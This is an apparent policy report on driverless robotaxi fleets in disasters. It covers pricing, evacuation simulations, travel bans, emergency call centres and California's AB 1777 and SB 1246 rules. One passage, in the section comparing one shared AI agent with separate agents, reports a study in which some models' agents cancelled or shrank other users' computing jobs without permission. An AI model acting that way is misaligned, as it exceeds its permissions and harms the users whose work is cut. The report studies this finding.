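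The best evidence for surge pricing comes from a 26-minute failure of Uber's pricing system in New York early on New Year's Day 2015, which kept fares at their ordinary level during one of the busiest hours of the year. Jonathan Hall, Cory Kendrick and the University of Chicago's Chris Nosko found that waits grew and a much smaller share of requests ended in a ride. Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber, and New Year's Eve isn't a disaster, but the result is what one would expect when low fares attract riders and give drivers no extra reason to come.

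Much of that argument fails for robotaxis. A higher fare doesn't bring out more cars, because the operator already decides how many to send. It only makes some riders give up, unless the prospect of such fares leads the company to buy spare cars in advance. This helps somewhat when many of those riders could walk, but clearly displaying a two-hour wait would do the same without favouring the rich.

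California generally forbids sellers from raising prices for transport and other essentials by more than 10% after officials declare an emergency. That rule wouldn't normally cover a fireworks crowd or the first hours of a blackout, before any declaration. An operator that wants to avoid Uber's experience in Sydney therefore needs its own trigger for freezing fares, such as a sudden jump in requests from one district.

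### Lending the cars' batteries to a hospital

Electric robotaxis could also serve people who aren't riding in them, by supplying electricity. Liu and colleagues simulated a one-hour power cut at a large hospital in western Paris, starting at 5:30 p.m. The hospital needed about 3,126 kilowatts. Six generators supplied 3,000, and the robotaxis had to drive there and supply the other 126.

Of the 30 cars, 23 discharged some power, together about 140 kilowatt-hours. Only seven did so for the whole hour, while the others did so between trips. Some cars gave up trips they would otherwise have made, but other cars seem to have taken those passengers. Over the day, the 292 passengers waited a total of 36 minutes longer than they would have without the power cut. Liu and colleagues calculated that using the cars would cost less than using a seventh generator unless such cuts happened more than 121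 times a year.

The added waiting time for passengers depended heavily on when the power cut happened. A cut from 7:30 to 8:30 a.m. added 990 minutes of waiting, because most morning passengers were far from the hospital. Longer cuts added disproportionately more waiting, because unserved passengers accumulated. Equipment that charged and discharged ten times as fast eliminated the 990 minutes, because fewer cars had to be at the hospital at any moment.

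This is encouraging for a fault at one building, but it is weak evidence about a citywide blackout. The simulated power cut affected only the hospital, and the model had no roads, so the cars could not get stuck on the way. In a real blackout, they would have to cross junctions without working traffic lights while more people than usual wanted rides, and their depots might be unable to recharge them. The fleet also supplied only about 4% of the hospital's power. An operator could reasonably promise a hospital a few well-charged cars parked nearby, but it shouldn't count on calling 23 cars away from their trips.

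### One agent for everyone, or one each

A dispatcher can balance riders against each other because it sees all their requests. People are starting to use their own AI agents to make bookings, and in a surge thousands of these agents could compete for the same cars or medical appointments. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared separate agents with a single agent serving everyone, in 77 simulated scenarios across four settings, using up to five recent models. The single agent did better in all four.

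Their clinic task is the closest to an emergency. Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, so an agent has to move a routine appointment, book the urgent patient before a deadline and find the displaced patient another time. When each patient's details arrived in pieces over several calls, a single agent running Claude Opus 5 managed this in about 85% of cases, compared with 70% for a team with one agent per caller. With GPT-5.6-sol, the single agent managed it in 93% of cases and the team in 57%. When each patient gave all the details in one call, the gap between the single agent and the team shrank to four percentage points or less for three of the five models.

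Missing information explains only some of the missed cases. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed after piecemeal calls, at least one agent had learned every relevant fact by the end. The agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. Letting agents message each other didn't help, and Opus 5 teams did better without messages.

In another setting, agents shared a computing budget too small for all their users' jobs. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Some models' agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs several times per run without permission. Those runs usually produced more valuable work overall, but an operator would struggle to defend this to the people whose jobs were cancelled.

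Paliskara and colleagues then told the clinic agents to book urgent patients the same day, to act on information from other callers and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from about 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent that had not received these instructions. In the computing setting, teams with a lead agent that ranked jobs by value also beat the single agent for groups of four and eight users, but not for sixteen. So the teams had struggled at least partly because they lacked an agreed priority rule. A company can easily impose such a rule in its own clinic, but it is much harder to impose one on agents that belong to strangers.

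Another problem is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents at a time chose where to send their requests, and a group could complete up to eight jobs. Showing each agent a different number raised the average from 6.00 jobs to 7.25 for a model called Sol, and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. Sol's groups did worse when all nine agents saw the same number than when they saw none. The numbers made no difference to Haiku, whose agents all chose the same option every time. For Sol and Gemini, different numbers spread out the agents' choices, much as random delays spread out retries. The same method might keep identical cars from all heading for the same charger.

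### AI at the emergency call centre

Emergency call centres also face surges, and they can't turn callers away. On the day of the December 2025 blackout, San Francisco's 911 operators received about 43% more calls than average. If software could safely have handled three in ten of them, the operators would have had about as many calls as on an average day, although the rest would probably have been harder and longer.

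The best measurements come from Copenhagen, where Stig Blomberg and colleagues tested software designed to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls. They ran it on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned an arrest. The software recognised 84% of the arrests, while the human dispatchers had recognised 73%, and it typically did so about ten seconds sooner. But only about one in five of its alerts was correct, compared with one in three for the dispatchers. It would have caught roughly 107 more arrests and raised about 1,600 more false alarms.

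A later randomised trial found less benefit. When the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, it alerted the dispatcher in a random half of cases. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Software that is good at recognising an emergency may therefore add little when a trained person is already listening. It might help more when that person is exhausted or the caller is still on hold, but neither study tested a surge. False alarms would also take up dispatchers' time, which is scarce in a surge.

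Several American counties let AI answer their non-emergency lines so that staff can concentrate on 911. There appears to be no controlled measurement of such a system during a disaster. It may help because dozens of people often report the same fire, and software could take all those calls at once and merge them. But it might also file a call as a duplicate when the caller is trapped on the third floor. AI call-takers are also a fleet, so if the model misunderstands an accent or a word for a local hazard, it does so on every line. A centre should therefore let any caller join the human queue immediately and count how many ask to.

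### Who can change the priorities

On most days, the order of service depends on weights that the operator's engineers set in the dispatch software. In California, the Public Utilities Commission and the Department of Motor Vehicles regulate robotaxis, and a mayor has little authority over them. The commission's staff asked Waymo how it keeps riders safe on board during operational disruptions, which is a separate issue from who gets a car. Waymo supplied its procedures in May 2026, according to a letter from the commission's licensing manager, Huneycutt (2026).

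Officials have changed the priorities by telephone. During the December blackout, Mayor Lurie called Waymo's co-chief executive and asked the company to "get the cars off the road immediately", according to San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), and Waymo complied. This worked because the mayor could reach the executive directly and the company was willing, but riders, hospitals and other cities had no way to know what rule now applied or when it would end. A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin announced after the July gridlock would give officials a formal way to keep driverless cars out of a danger area, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). The bill would not decide which riders are served first.

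An operator could settle much of this beforehand by writing two or three crisis settings and naming the duty managers who may switch them on. One setting might freeze fares, put registered hospital staff first and keep a tenth of the cars in reserve. Each setting should end after a few hours unless a manager renews it, because temporary priorities easily become permanent.

The record of the decision should show who made it, when, on what evidence and at whose request. Software should write the record automatically, since people in a crisis put paperwork last, as SFMTA found when it tried to count its own blackout incidents. The record should also include the time and district of each request the fleet refused, because a list of completed trips wouldn't show whether the fleet had abandoned a neighbourhood or nobody there had called it.

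## Using an automated fleet in an evacuation

Priority rules help little in an evacuation, because almost everyone who requests a car has an urgent reason to leave. How many people the fleet can move and how much road space it uses matter more. Driverless cars could carry people who don't have a car, and they could all follow one plan. But they could also block the few roads out, or be unavailable when needed.

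### What happens in real evacuations

A few people leave before a compulsory evacuation order, departures rise steeply after it, and others keep leaving in smaller numbers long afterward. *A Simulation-Based Framework for Leveraging Shared Autonomous Vehicles to Enhance Disaster Evacuations* (Sevim, Guo and Ozguven, 2025) reports this S-shaped pattern in departures from Cape May County, New Jersey, before Hurricane Irene. A fleet therefore gets most of its requests within a few hours, even when a hurricane is forecast days ahead.

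The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 gave far less warning. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2026) studied them with phone locations that Facebook releases to disaster researchers. The study divided the area into squares 2.4 kilometres wide and compared the number of users in each square, at eight-hour intervals, with the normal number. In the official evacuation zones, the largest drop in the number of people present was about 60% around the Palisades fire and about 40% around the Eaton fire. The true drops may be larger, because Facebook protects privacy by blending each square's count with those of its neighbours, which makes an empty square look partly occupied.

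Their departure curves are harder to use because the published formula counts someone who left on the first evening again in every later eight-hour period. Even a town that emptied at once would show a slow climb, so the curves' value of about 40% after 24 hours is not the share of residents who had left by then.

The clearest finding is that most deaths in the Eaton fire happened where evacuation orders came late. The fire started at 6:18 p.m. East Altadena received an order that evening, but the part of Altadena west of Lake Avenue received none until 3:25 the next morning. All 17 deaths that Jiang and colleagues counted happened west of Lake Avenue, 15 of them in the area that got its first order at 3:25. More robotaxis would have done little for people who were asleep and had no warning. The places with both heavy damage and low evacuation also tended to have more non-white residents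 and fewer graduates, so a fleet that waits for app bookings could easily miss the people who most need a ride.

Most of the journeys were short, with an average of 9.3 kilometres for the Palisades fire and 4.6 kilometres for the Eaton fire. A robotaxi can cover those distances on a low battery, but hurricane evacuees may have to travel hundreds of kilometres.

Officials sometimes open the inbound lanes of a motorway to outbound traffic during a hurricane evacuation, which is called contraflow. American planners have estimated that reversing both inbound lanes of a four-lane motorway adds about two-thirds to its outbound capacity. Contraflow suits private cars, which leave once, but a robotaxi has to return for its next passengers, and contraflow closes the road it would return on. During Hurricane Rita in 2005, officials in the Houston area abandoned contraflow so that supplies could come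 in, according to Lee and Kockelman in *Shared Autonomous Vehicles for Efficient First-Mile Connection to Evacuate Vulnerable Populations*.

Contraflow also doesn't help people without cars. Weeks before Rita, as Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans, officials sent many residents who relied on public transport to shelters inside the city instead of evacuating them. The strongest reason to want a driverless fleet in an evacuation is to get people like these out.

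Abandoned vehicles then block part of the remaining road. Many cars ran out of fuel in the long queues before Hurricane Rita. In the Palisades fire, drivers left their cars on and around Sunset Boulevard and fled on foot, and a bulldozer had to push the cars aside to let fire engines through. A robotaxi without a passenger could park itself before the road jams, but if it stalls in a lane, it also blocks the road and has to be moved.

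### What simulations of driverless evacuations found

Nobody has yet evacuated a city with robotaxis, so the evidence on how well this would work comes from simulations. Lee and Kockelman simulated a hurricane evacuation of the coast around Houston, where about 895,000 people would have to leave before the strongest storms. About 4% of the evacuees had no seat in a household car. Driverless cars took these people from home to one of six bus stations, and buses with human drivers took them to safety. Keeping the cars inside the danger zone avoids long empty return trips.

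The fleets had between 200 and 1,200 cars. With 200 five-seat cars, people waited an hour on average to be picked up, and with 600 they waited 19 minutes. The 600-car fleet got the average person to safety about half an hour sooner, but doubling it to 1,200 saved only five more minutes. Lee and Kockelman therefore recommended 600, or one car for every 14 people who needed one. They simulated only a fifth of the population, so the real coast would need nearly 3,000 cars, or about three-quarters of Waymo's national fleet in October 2026.

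They also replaced the driverless cars with human-driven ones, and the average journey took 9.4% longer. The driverless cars in the model updated their routes every second and the human drivers only every ten minutes, so a taxi driver with a good navigation app might close much of the gap. People also reached safety about 10% later when everyone refused to ride with strangers.

Sevim and colleagues studied Sumter County, Florida, which has about 137,000 residents, many of them old or disabled. In their baseline, everyone left within six hours in private cars carrying five people each. They then moved vulnerable residents into 25-seat driverless shuttles. Total travel time rose by 1.6% with 424 shuttles, enough for a fifth of the vulnerable group, but fell by 36% with 1,492, enough for all of them. The county also emptied sooner as the number of shuttles grew, although they show clearance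 times only in charts.

The 36% is a rough guide at best. The baseline total works out at under four minutes per vehicle for an average trip of 24 kilometres, so it can't be the time that all the vehicles spent on the road. It may be an average over the course of the simulation. Some of the improvement must also come from taking cars off the road, which ordinary buses would do too, because the county needed 21% fewer vehicles once vulnerable people shared shuttles. When Sevim and colleagues tested buses with the same number of seats, travel times were longer than with shuttles, but they had also made the buses slower to accelerate and unable to change route, which a real bus driver with a radio can do.

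Neither simulation modelled the failures most likely to occur: failed communications, low charge and overloaded remote assistants. Sevim and colleagues assumed that any number of shuttles would be available at once. They simulated flooding by closing three stretches of road, and the shuttles did better than private cars because they could go round the closures. When traffic locked up completely, however, the simulator removed vehicles and put them back later, which no operator can do.

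*A Co-Simulation Study to Assess the Impacts of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) simulated both the traffic on Interstate 75 in Florida before Hurricane Irma and the radio messages between vehicles. With a quarter of the vehicles automated and exchanging messages, potential collisions fell by up to 42.5%. Fewer crashes would keep an evacuation route open, which could matter more than a small gain in speed. But the simulated vehicles were already on a motorway, so the result gives little guidance on a fleet that has to fetch people, recharge and request help.

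### Moving 10,000 people

Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has to move 10,000 people, three to a car, with a 90-minute round trip and no failures. Each wave carries 2,400 people, so four waves carry 9,600. The last 400 leave in a fifth wave six hours after the start and reach safety 45 minutes later, so the evacuation takes about seven hours.

If 300 of the cars are stalled or uncharged, each wave carries only 1,500 people, so the evacuation takes seven waves and about ten hours.

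| Vehicles | Round trip | Last person safe after |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cars | 90 minutes | 6¾ hours |
| 500 cars | 90 minutes | 9¾ hours |
| 500 cars, roads jammed | 3 hours | 19½ hours |
| 100 buses with 40 seats | 90 minutes | 3¾ hours |

The third row is the most worrying, because stalled cars help to cause the jam that slows the others. A planner should look for buses first, because they need 250 trips out, while the cars need more than 3,300 (last row). Cars are better at reaching scattered homes and carrying people who can't walk to a bus stop, which is how Lee and Kockelman used them.

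Even the first row overstates what the cars can do on their charge. If a round trip uses 20 kilowatt-hours, a car with a full 90-kilowatt-hour battery can make three trips and keep a third of its charge in reserve. Three waves carry 7,200 people. If all 800 cars then queue for 100 fast chargers, at 45 minutes each, the last passengers reach safety after nearly ten hours, even if no car breaks down. Charging some of the cars during the first wave would save part of that time, as would driving people only as far as a nearby bus station.

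Residents with electric cars will want the same chargers as the fleet. They may have to stop several times on a long evacuation, so they depend heavily on public charging stations, according to *Dynamic Deployment of Mobile Charging Trucks During Natural Disaster Evacuation* (2026). *Equivalent Circuit Model based Electric Vehicle Evacuation with Mobile Charging Stations* (2026) adds that the power grid limits how many cars can charge, which traditional evacuation planning does not account for. Both papers propose bringing chargers to the cars. This would also keep a robotaxi operator's cars out of the public queue, though charging trucks would still have to get through the traffic.

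### Whether the cars will be there

An operator may withdraw its fleet just when people need it. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the storms of late November 2026, after city officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, and that Mayor Lurie thanked the company. Waymo's cars had had trouble in floodwater a few days earlier, so the pause was probably the right decision. But if the flooding had forced an evacuation, a plan that relied on those cars would have failed.

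The cars may also be unable to use freeways. That same month, California's motor vehicle regulator temporarily barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Three of its cars had entered an active construction zone on a freeway. Another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles setting up a blockade on Interstate 280, ABC News reported. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The incidents are as relevant as the ban because evacuation routes often have closed lanes and police blockades. If losing the freeways lengthened each round trip from 90 minutes to two hours, the 800 cars in the example would need nine hours instead of seven.

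A city could therefore end up worse off if its residents gave up their own cars because robotaxis were cheap and reliable on ordinary days. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for emergency planning that accounts for mass dependence on automated vehicles. In 2024 a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, recommended that planners also consider how the loss of driving skills would affect evacuations. This problem is distant, because today's fleets have only a few thousand cars and can't replace the private cars of a large city. But some residents already have no car and may be counting on robotaxis. A city should find out who they are, and keep buses and drivers for them until an operator has promised a specific number of charged cars and shown that it can supply them.

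### When every car takes the same road

Suppose 4,000 cars an hour want to leave a town that has two roads out. The main road takes 20 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 100 cars an hour that use it. The back road takes 65 minutes however many cars use it. A planner that assigns each car the quickest route sends all 4,000 down the main road, which then takes 60 minutes. No driver would save time by switching, because the back road is five minutes slower.

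If half of the cars take the back road anyway, the main road takes only 40 minutes. Two thousand cars save 20 minutes each and two thousand lose five, so the average falls from 60 minutes to 52½. Traffic engineers call the outcome with every car on the main road a user equilibrium, and the even split is roughly what they call a system optimum. Drivers who choose for themselves tend towards the user equilibrium, but a fleet operator could choose the system optimum because it decides where its cars go.

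The passengers on the slow road have reason to object. Five extra minutes matter little in a hurricane evacuation two days before landfall, but they could be fatal if a fire is approaching the back road. The operator should therefore spread cars only among roads that emergency managers consider safe, and give the fastest road to the people in the most danger. The fleet also needs to be large enough to affect traffic. If it makes up 2% of the traffic, sending all 80 of its cars down the back road saves everyone else less than a minute.

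Rerouting too eagerly can create new jams. If every car heads for a clear back road at the same moment, they may fill it and all turn round again. To prevent this in their flood scenarios, Sevim and colleagues let shuttles look for a new route only every three minutes, and switch only if it was at least 10% quicker. Before the flood, the shuttles travelled slightly farther on average than the private cars in the baseline, yet the county emptied sooner. Each shuttle was still looking for its own quickest route, so the gain came from reacting to traffic, not from sending some passengers on slower routes to help others. A fleet that deliberately spread its vehicles across the roads might do better still.

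Navigation apps have already shown what can happen when many cars use the same route planner. In 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, a borough beside one of the busiest bridges into New York, closed most of its side streets to outsiders at rush hour because apps were sending so many drivers through them. During the Skirball fire in Los Angeles in December 2017, police asked drivers not to rely on navigation apps because they were directing people into burning neighbourhoods, where the streets were empty. An app that measures only traffic can't distinguish a quiet street from one that people have fled, and a robotaxi fleet with the same kind of planner would make the same mistake with every car.

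Language models could add to the herding, because many people may ask the same model which way to go. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models give similar answers even to questions with countless good ones. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers were versions of two, time as a river and time as a weaver. A question about the safest road out of town has far fewer plausible answers, so models are even more likely to agree. Apparently no one has measured whether chatbots send real evacuees the same way, and people who ask from different addresses should get somewhat different routes. One remedy is to give the model current road conditions and have it divide people among several approved routes, much as different numbers spread out the choices of identical agents in the experiments on shared capacity.

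### Following a faulty robot

A 2016 experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology suggests that people often follow a machine even when it gives bad directions. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard, Alan Wagner and colleagues had volunteers follow a robot, labelled as an emergency guide, to a meeting room. For half of the 26 people in the main test, the robot went into the wrong room on the way. The experimenters then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

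All 26 people went the way the robot pointed, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot appeared to break down beforehand or pointed into a dark room with no visible way out. Even when it pointed into the dark room, most people did not leave by the door they knew.

The volunteers had understandable reasons to defer to the robot. They were on a university campus, where they could reasonably assume that nobody would put them in real danger, and a robot labelled as a guide might have known of a better exit. The groups in the study were small. But a robotaxi passenger in an unfamiliar city has similar reasons to defer to the car and fewer ways to check its decisions.

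The same team got a different result in a 2017 study in which people worked through a virtual maze on a computer with a robot's help. When the robot guided them badly, the trust they reported fell by about half, and most of those who lost trust also stopped using the robot. Perhaps people judge a robot more calmly at a desk, or perhaps smoke and an alarm leave them no time to recall its mistakes. Either explanation would make surveys a poor guide to what passengers will do in a fire.

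Wagner later worked with Colin Holbrook to study decisions under pressure outside evacuations. In their 2024 experiments, people on a simulated drone mission decided whether briefly shown targets were enemies or civilians. A robot then gave its own answer, which was random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds well over half the time.

An apology can restore trust without making the machine any more reliable. In 2015, Robinette, Howard and Wagner found that a robot regained more trust if it apologised when it next needed people to follow it than if it apologised straight after its mistake. An operator could use a well-timed apology to get frightened passengers into a car, whether or not the car is safe.

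In an evacuation, it would help to have a screen that shows passengers where the car is going, when it last received road information and whether a person has checked the route. Passengers also need a way to stop the car and get out, even if a few will use it unwisely, because someone who sees flames ahead has better information than a 20-minute-old map can provide.

### Travel bans at the touch of a button

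A government that can direct a fleet out of a city can also stop it from moving. Goodall, whose staffing estimates appeared earlier, worries that automation will make citywide travel bans so easy to impose that officials use them more often, for longer and over wider areas.

The main example is Boston in April 2013, when the governor asked people across the area to stay indoors while police searched for the surviving marathon bomber. Public transport stopped, businesses closed and the streets were almost empty for most of a day. Enforcing a ban on unwilling people would have been very difficult. Boston could have about one police officer on duty for every 634 residents, while crowd control normally takes one for every 100. Goodall calculates that the city would need about six times as many police as usual, which it could not afford for long.

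Automated cars would remove much of the work of enforcing road closures. Officials would have to persuade only a few companies to mark roads as closed on their maps. American law bars state and local authorities from jamming radio signals, but they already routinely send road closures to navigation services. A traffic cone or a strip of police tape might stop a driverless car even with no officer present, and passengers can't override the car if it has no steering wheel.

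There is a good argument for such bans in some emergencies. In a blizzard, each car that gets stuck blocks the snowploughs and ambulances behind it. In an evacuation, people who live outside the danger zone often leave too, and holding their cars back for a few hours could clear the road for those who have to go. Bans can also be popular, as the Boston one was. In a survey of 500 Massachusetts residents afterwards, 91% approved of what the government had done. Opinion was more divided in a national poll during the search, in which 48% worried that the government would go too far and 41% that it would not go far enough.

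It is unclear whether the Boston ban worked. Police did not find the suspect during it. Soon after the governor lifted the request, a resident just outside the search area found the suspect hiding in a boat in the back garden.

The cost argument also has a weakness, because cheaper enforcement would not reduce the economic losses from closed shops and offices. Goodall cites estimates of up to $333 million a day for those losses in Boston, which would still give officials a reason to hesitate. But the losses fall mostly on businesses and workers, while the government that makes the decision pays for the police, so cheaper enforcement could still tempt it. The danger also depends on how many people have no other way to travel. A ban on robotaxis today would leave nearly all private cars free to move, and it would mainly affect the residents without cars whom a fleet might otherwise help.

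Goodall therefore proposes several safeguards. Officials should request cooperation before they compel it, and restrict the smallest area for the shortest time. They should exempt medical trips, carers and essential workers, and the ban should end automatically unless someone renews it. Elected leaders should make the decision, not field commanders, because confining a whole city is a political choice as well as a tactical one. In a fire or flood, a ban also needs an exception for anyone trying to get out of danger. If the operator has closed every road on the map, a car might not leave a street that is about to burn, and its passengers may stay in their seats because they trust it.

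## Working with police, fire and emergency managers

A city's emergency staff must be able to reach the robotaxi operator and get cars moved, whether the city wants the cars to carry people out of danger or to keep off the roads. During the December 2025 blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers waited on hold and the mayor texted an executive. California has since put into law most of the arrangements a city needs.

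AB 1777, a 2024 California law, took effect on 1 July 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* gives its main text. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted accompanying regulations on 28 April 2026. The governor signed another law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, but its duties don't begin until 1 July 2028, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026).

| Duty | Starts | Time limit | What the company must do in that time |
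|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | July 2026 | 30 seconds | Pick up the call |
| Voice link in each car | July 2026 | 30 seconds | Connect the official to a remote operator |
| Order to leave an area | July 2026 | 2 minutes | Send its cars the instruction |
| Reply to that order | July 2028 | 2 minutes | Confirm that the order arrived |
| Technician on request | July 2028 | Immediately | Dispatch someone |
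| Clearing emergency scenes | July 2028 | 30 minutes after an official requests a technician | End the obstruction, or risk a fine |

Only the last duty depends on what happens in the street, so a company could meet all the others without moving its cars.

### The hotline

Under AB 1777, the hotline must be free for public agencies and open whenever one of the company's driverless cars is on a public road. The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of all those cars. They must also be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The statute puts "or" between these abilities, so a company could argue that one of them is enough. Driverless trucks of 10,001 pounds or more need the hotline but not the voice link.

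San Francisco's 31 calls in December took 156 minutes over five hours, about half of one person's working time, and most of that was waiting. A few people with no other duties could probably have answered every call within 30 seconds.

An earthquake would be harder, because police, firefighters, bus controllers and neighbouring counties would all call at once. If 100 calls arrived in ten minutes and each took three minutes, they would keep 30 people busy, and the company would need more staff than that to answer every call on time. Answering quickly also helps little if the person who answers then has to wait for a remote assistant or a retrieval crew.

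For a large event, one open line between the company and the city's emergency operations centre makes more sense. A dispatcher could then report 20 cars in one call and say which to move first. Waymo told the state utilities commission that it has incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call. One of those managers could sit in the city's centre during a crisis, so that dispatchers wouldn't need to call the hotline at all.

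### A shared map of stopped cars

Before an ambulance leaves, the dispatcher choosing its route needs to know where the stopped cars are. AB 1777 requires the company to monitor every car continuously but doesn't require it to share the information. Under SB 1246, if a fleetwide failure may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency crews, the company must immediately give local authorities, including emergency dispatch, the location and status of the affected cars.

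The law doesn't set a format for sharing the locations of stopped cars. Reading 300 addresses to dispatchers at ten seconds each would take 50 minutes, and many would be out of date by the end. A live feed into the dispatchers' own map would work much better. If it showed only stopped cars, it would also reveal little about passengers' ordinary trips.

A map of a fleet's cars is least reliable when the cars lose their radio link, because it then shows only their last known positions. It should also show when each car was last in contact. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to monitor their cars over a redundant communications network and to describe what happens if the link fails. The backup won't help much if a blackout disables both the main link and the backup.

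SB 1246 also defines a fleetwide failure rather narrowly. The failure must arise from shared software, communications, navigation or another "shared operational system", and must either immobilise a substantial number of cars or make them unable to drive properly. The December backlog probably qualifies, because all the cars shared one remote-assistance system. Dispatchers needed a map just as much during the jam of 4 July 2026, but that jam may not qualify if ordinary congestion trapped most of the cars.

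### Orders to leave an area

A geofencing directive is an official electronic order for a fleet to leave or avoid a specified area. Under AB 1777, an emergency official can identify the area by address, junction, coordinates or any other customary method. The official must state how long the order lasts and can extend it later. The company must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area" within two minutes of receiving the order, but the law sets no deadline for the cars to leave.

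The DMV's publicity makes the rule sound stronger than it is. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that any car already inside the zone "must exit" and that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. An earlier draft did prohibit driverless cars from operating in the zone, but California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) replaced that ban with the duty to issue direction. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department agreed with commenters that the draft went beyond the statute.

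The weaker wording is fairer to a company whose cars are stuck, because a literal ban on operating would have forbidden even driving themselves out. But the weaker wording also allows a company to comply fully even if none of its cars move.

Suppose 100 robotaxis have to leave a district by its only usable lane, which crosses a junction where the traffic lights are out and about 500 vehicles an hour can get through. If they had the lane to themselves, they would all be out in 12 minutes. If nine human-driven vehicles were queuing for every robotaxi, the whole queue would take two hours to clear. The company would meet its two-minute limit in both cases. A robotaxi that has lost its connection or is waiting for a remote assistant may not leave at all.

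At the Chinatown fire during the blackout, dispatchers were calling about a Waymo in the fire crews' way eleven minutes after the city's first message to avoid the area. AB 1777 was not yet in force, but if it had been, Waymo could have met its duty by sending the car an instruction within two minutes, whether or not the car could obey it.

When several directives are in force at once, cars leaving one fire may drive into the path of engines heading for the next. One office in the city should therefore issue every directive and check it against the routes emergency crews are using. Suggesting a way out or a place to park would also help. Afterwards, the company could report how many cars were in the zone when the directive arrived and when the last one left, which would show whether directives work.

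Cities also have to sign up before an emergency. A company has 30 business days to give an official the information needed to send directives, so a city that first contacts the company during a wildfire could wait about six weeks before it can send one.

### Moving a car by hand

Each step in moving a robotaxi that blocks a fire crew takes somebody away from the emergency. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals, according to SFMTA. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away.

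A driverless car became stranded close to a grass fire near Redwood City in August 2025, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office. Cortese wrote SB 1246 and had reason to choose a bad case, but the incident suggests how long it can take to move a stranded car when something goes wrong.

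AB 1777 requires companies whose cars have an override to give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. Waymo's cars have an override, but according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), Zoox's cars have no steering wheel. For cars without manual controls, SB 1246 instead requires that remote staff be able to put the car in neutral, move it as an official directs, or switch it off. The DMV cannot let companies deploy cars that don't meet this requirement.

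Remote release works well for one car, but it needs a working network connection and an available member of staff, and a crisis may leave neither. Every car should therefore have a release that works without the network, such as a physical key carried in each fire engine. This creates some risk of theft, which is probably acceptable if the release only lets someone push or roll the car aside at low speed.

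Even an override that works every time takes up responders' time. If two firefighters need five minutes per car, moving 60 cars takes ten hours of combined work. Crews from other cities, who often help in a large disaster, may never have trained on the vehicle.

### Retrieval crews

State law does not require robotaxi companies to provide help at the scene until SB 1246 takes effect, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), an article for California's association of cities. From July 2028, a company must immediately send a "local incident technician", who can drive or tow the car away, whenever an emergency official requests one, and even without a request after a crash or another incident that leaves a car immobilised or obstructing traffic.

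Up to 63 cars needed retrieval during the December blackout. If 12 crews each took 45 minutes per car, clearing all 63 would take four and a half hours. Clearing them within half an hour would require about one crew per car, all already nearby. Crews on motorcycles or on foot might get through a jam that stops a tow truck, if the car only needs a driver.

Companies may use towing firms for this work, and one way to qualify under SB 1246 is to hire a firm that also has an agreement with the police or a transport agency. Those firms know the streets and the officers, but in a disaster the police, the city and several robotaxi companies may all need the same trucks. A city should check that nobody has promised the same truck to more than one customer.

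The law leaves arrival times to DMV guidelines, due by July 2028. The guidelines must account for the fleet's size and concentration and whether the company can handle several incidents at once. An earlier version of the bill would have required technicians to arrive within ten minutes, according to Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. The Assembly committee considered a fixed maximum unreasonable because traffic is unpredictable.

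The penalties are modest. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) summarises the main one as a fine for blocking responders for more than 30 minutes, but the 30 minutes begin only when an official requests a technician. In the December ambulance case, staff first called Waymo 14 minutes after the ambulance set out, so a 40-minute delay might have brought no fine. Dispatchers on hold can't make the request, so a slow hotline could also postpone the deadline.

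The maximum penalty is $10,000 for each car, plus $5,000 each time a company fails to dispatch a technician or notify the city as required. Fire department records list three obstructions during the blackout, so Waymo would have owed at most $30,000 in per-car penalties. The city would have to sue for the money, and a court could consider causes beyond the company's control.

### When to suspend service

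Neither AB 1777 nor SB 1246 sets a point at which an operator must stop taking passengers. Before April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. It can now order a company to run fewer cars, shorter hours or a smaller area. But a regulator can't easily use these powers during an emergency, so the operator and the city need their own rule for when to stop taking passengers.

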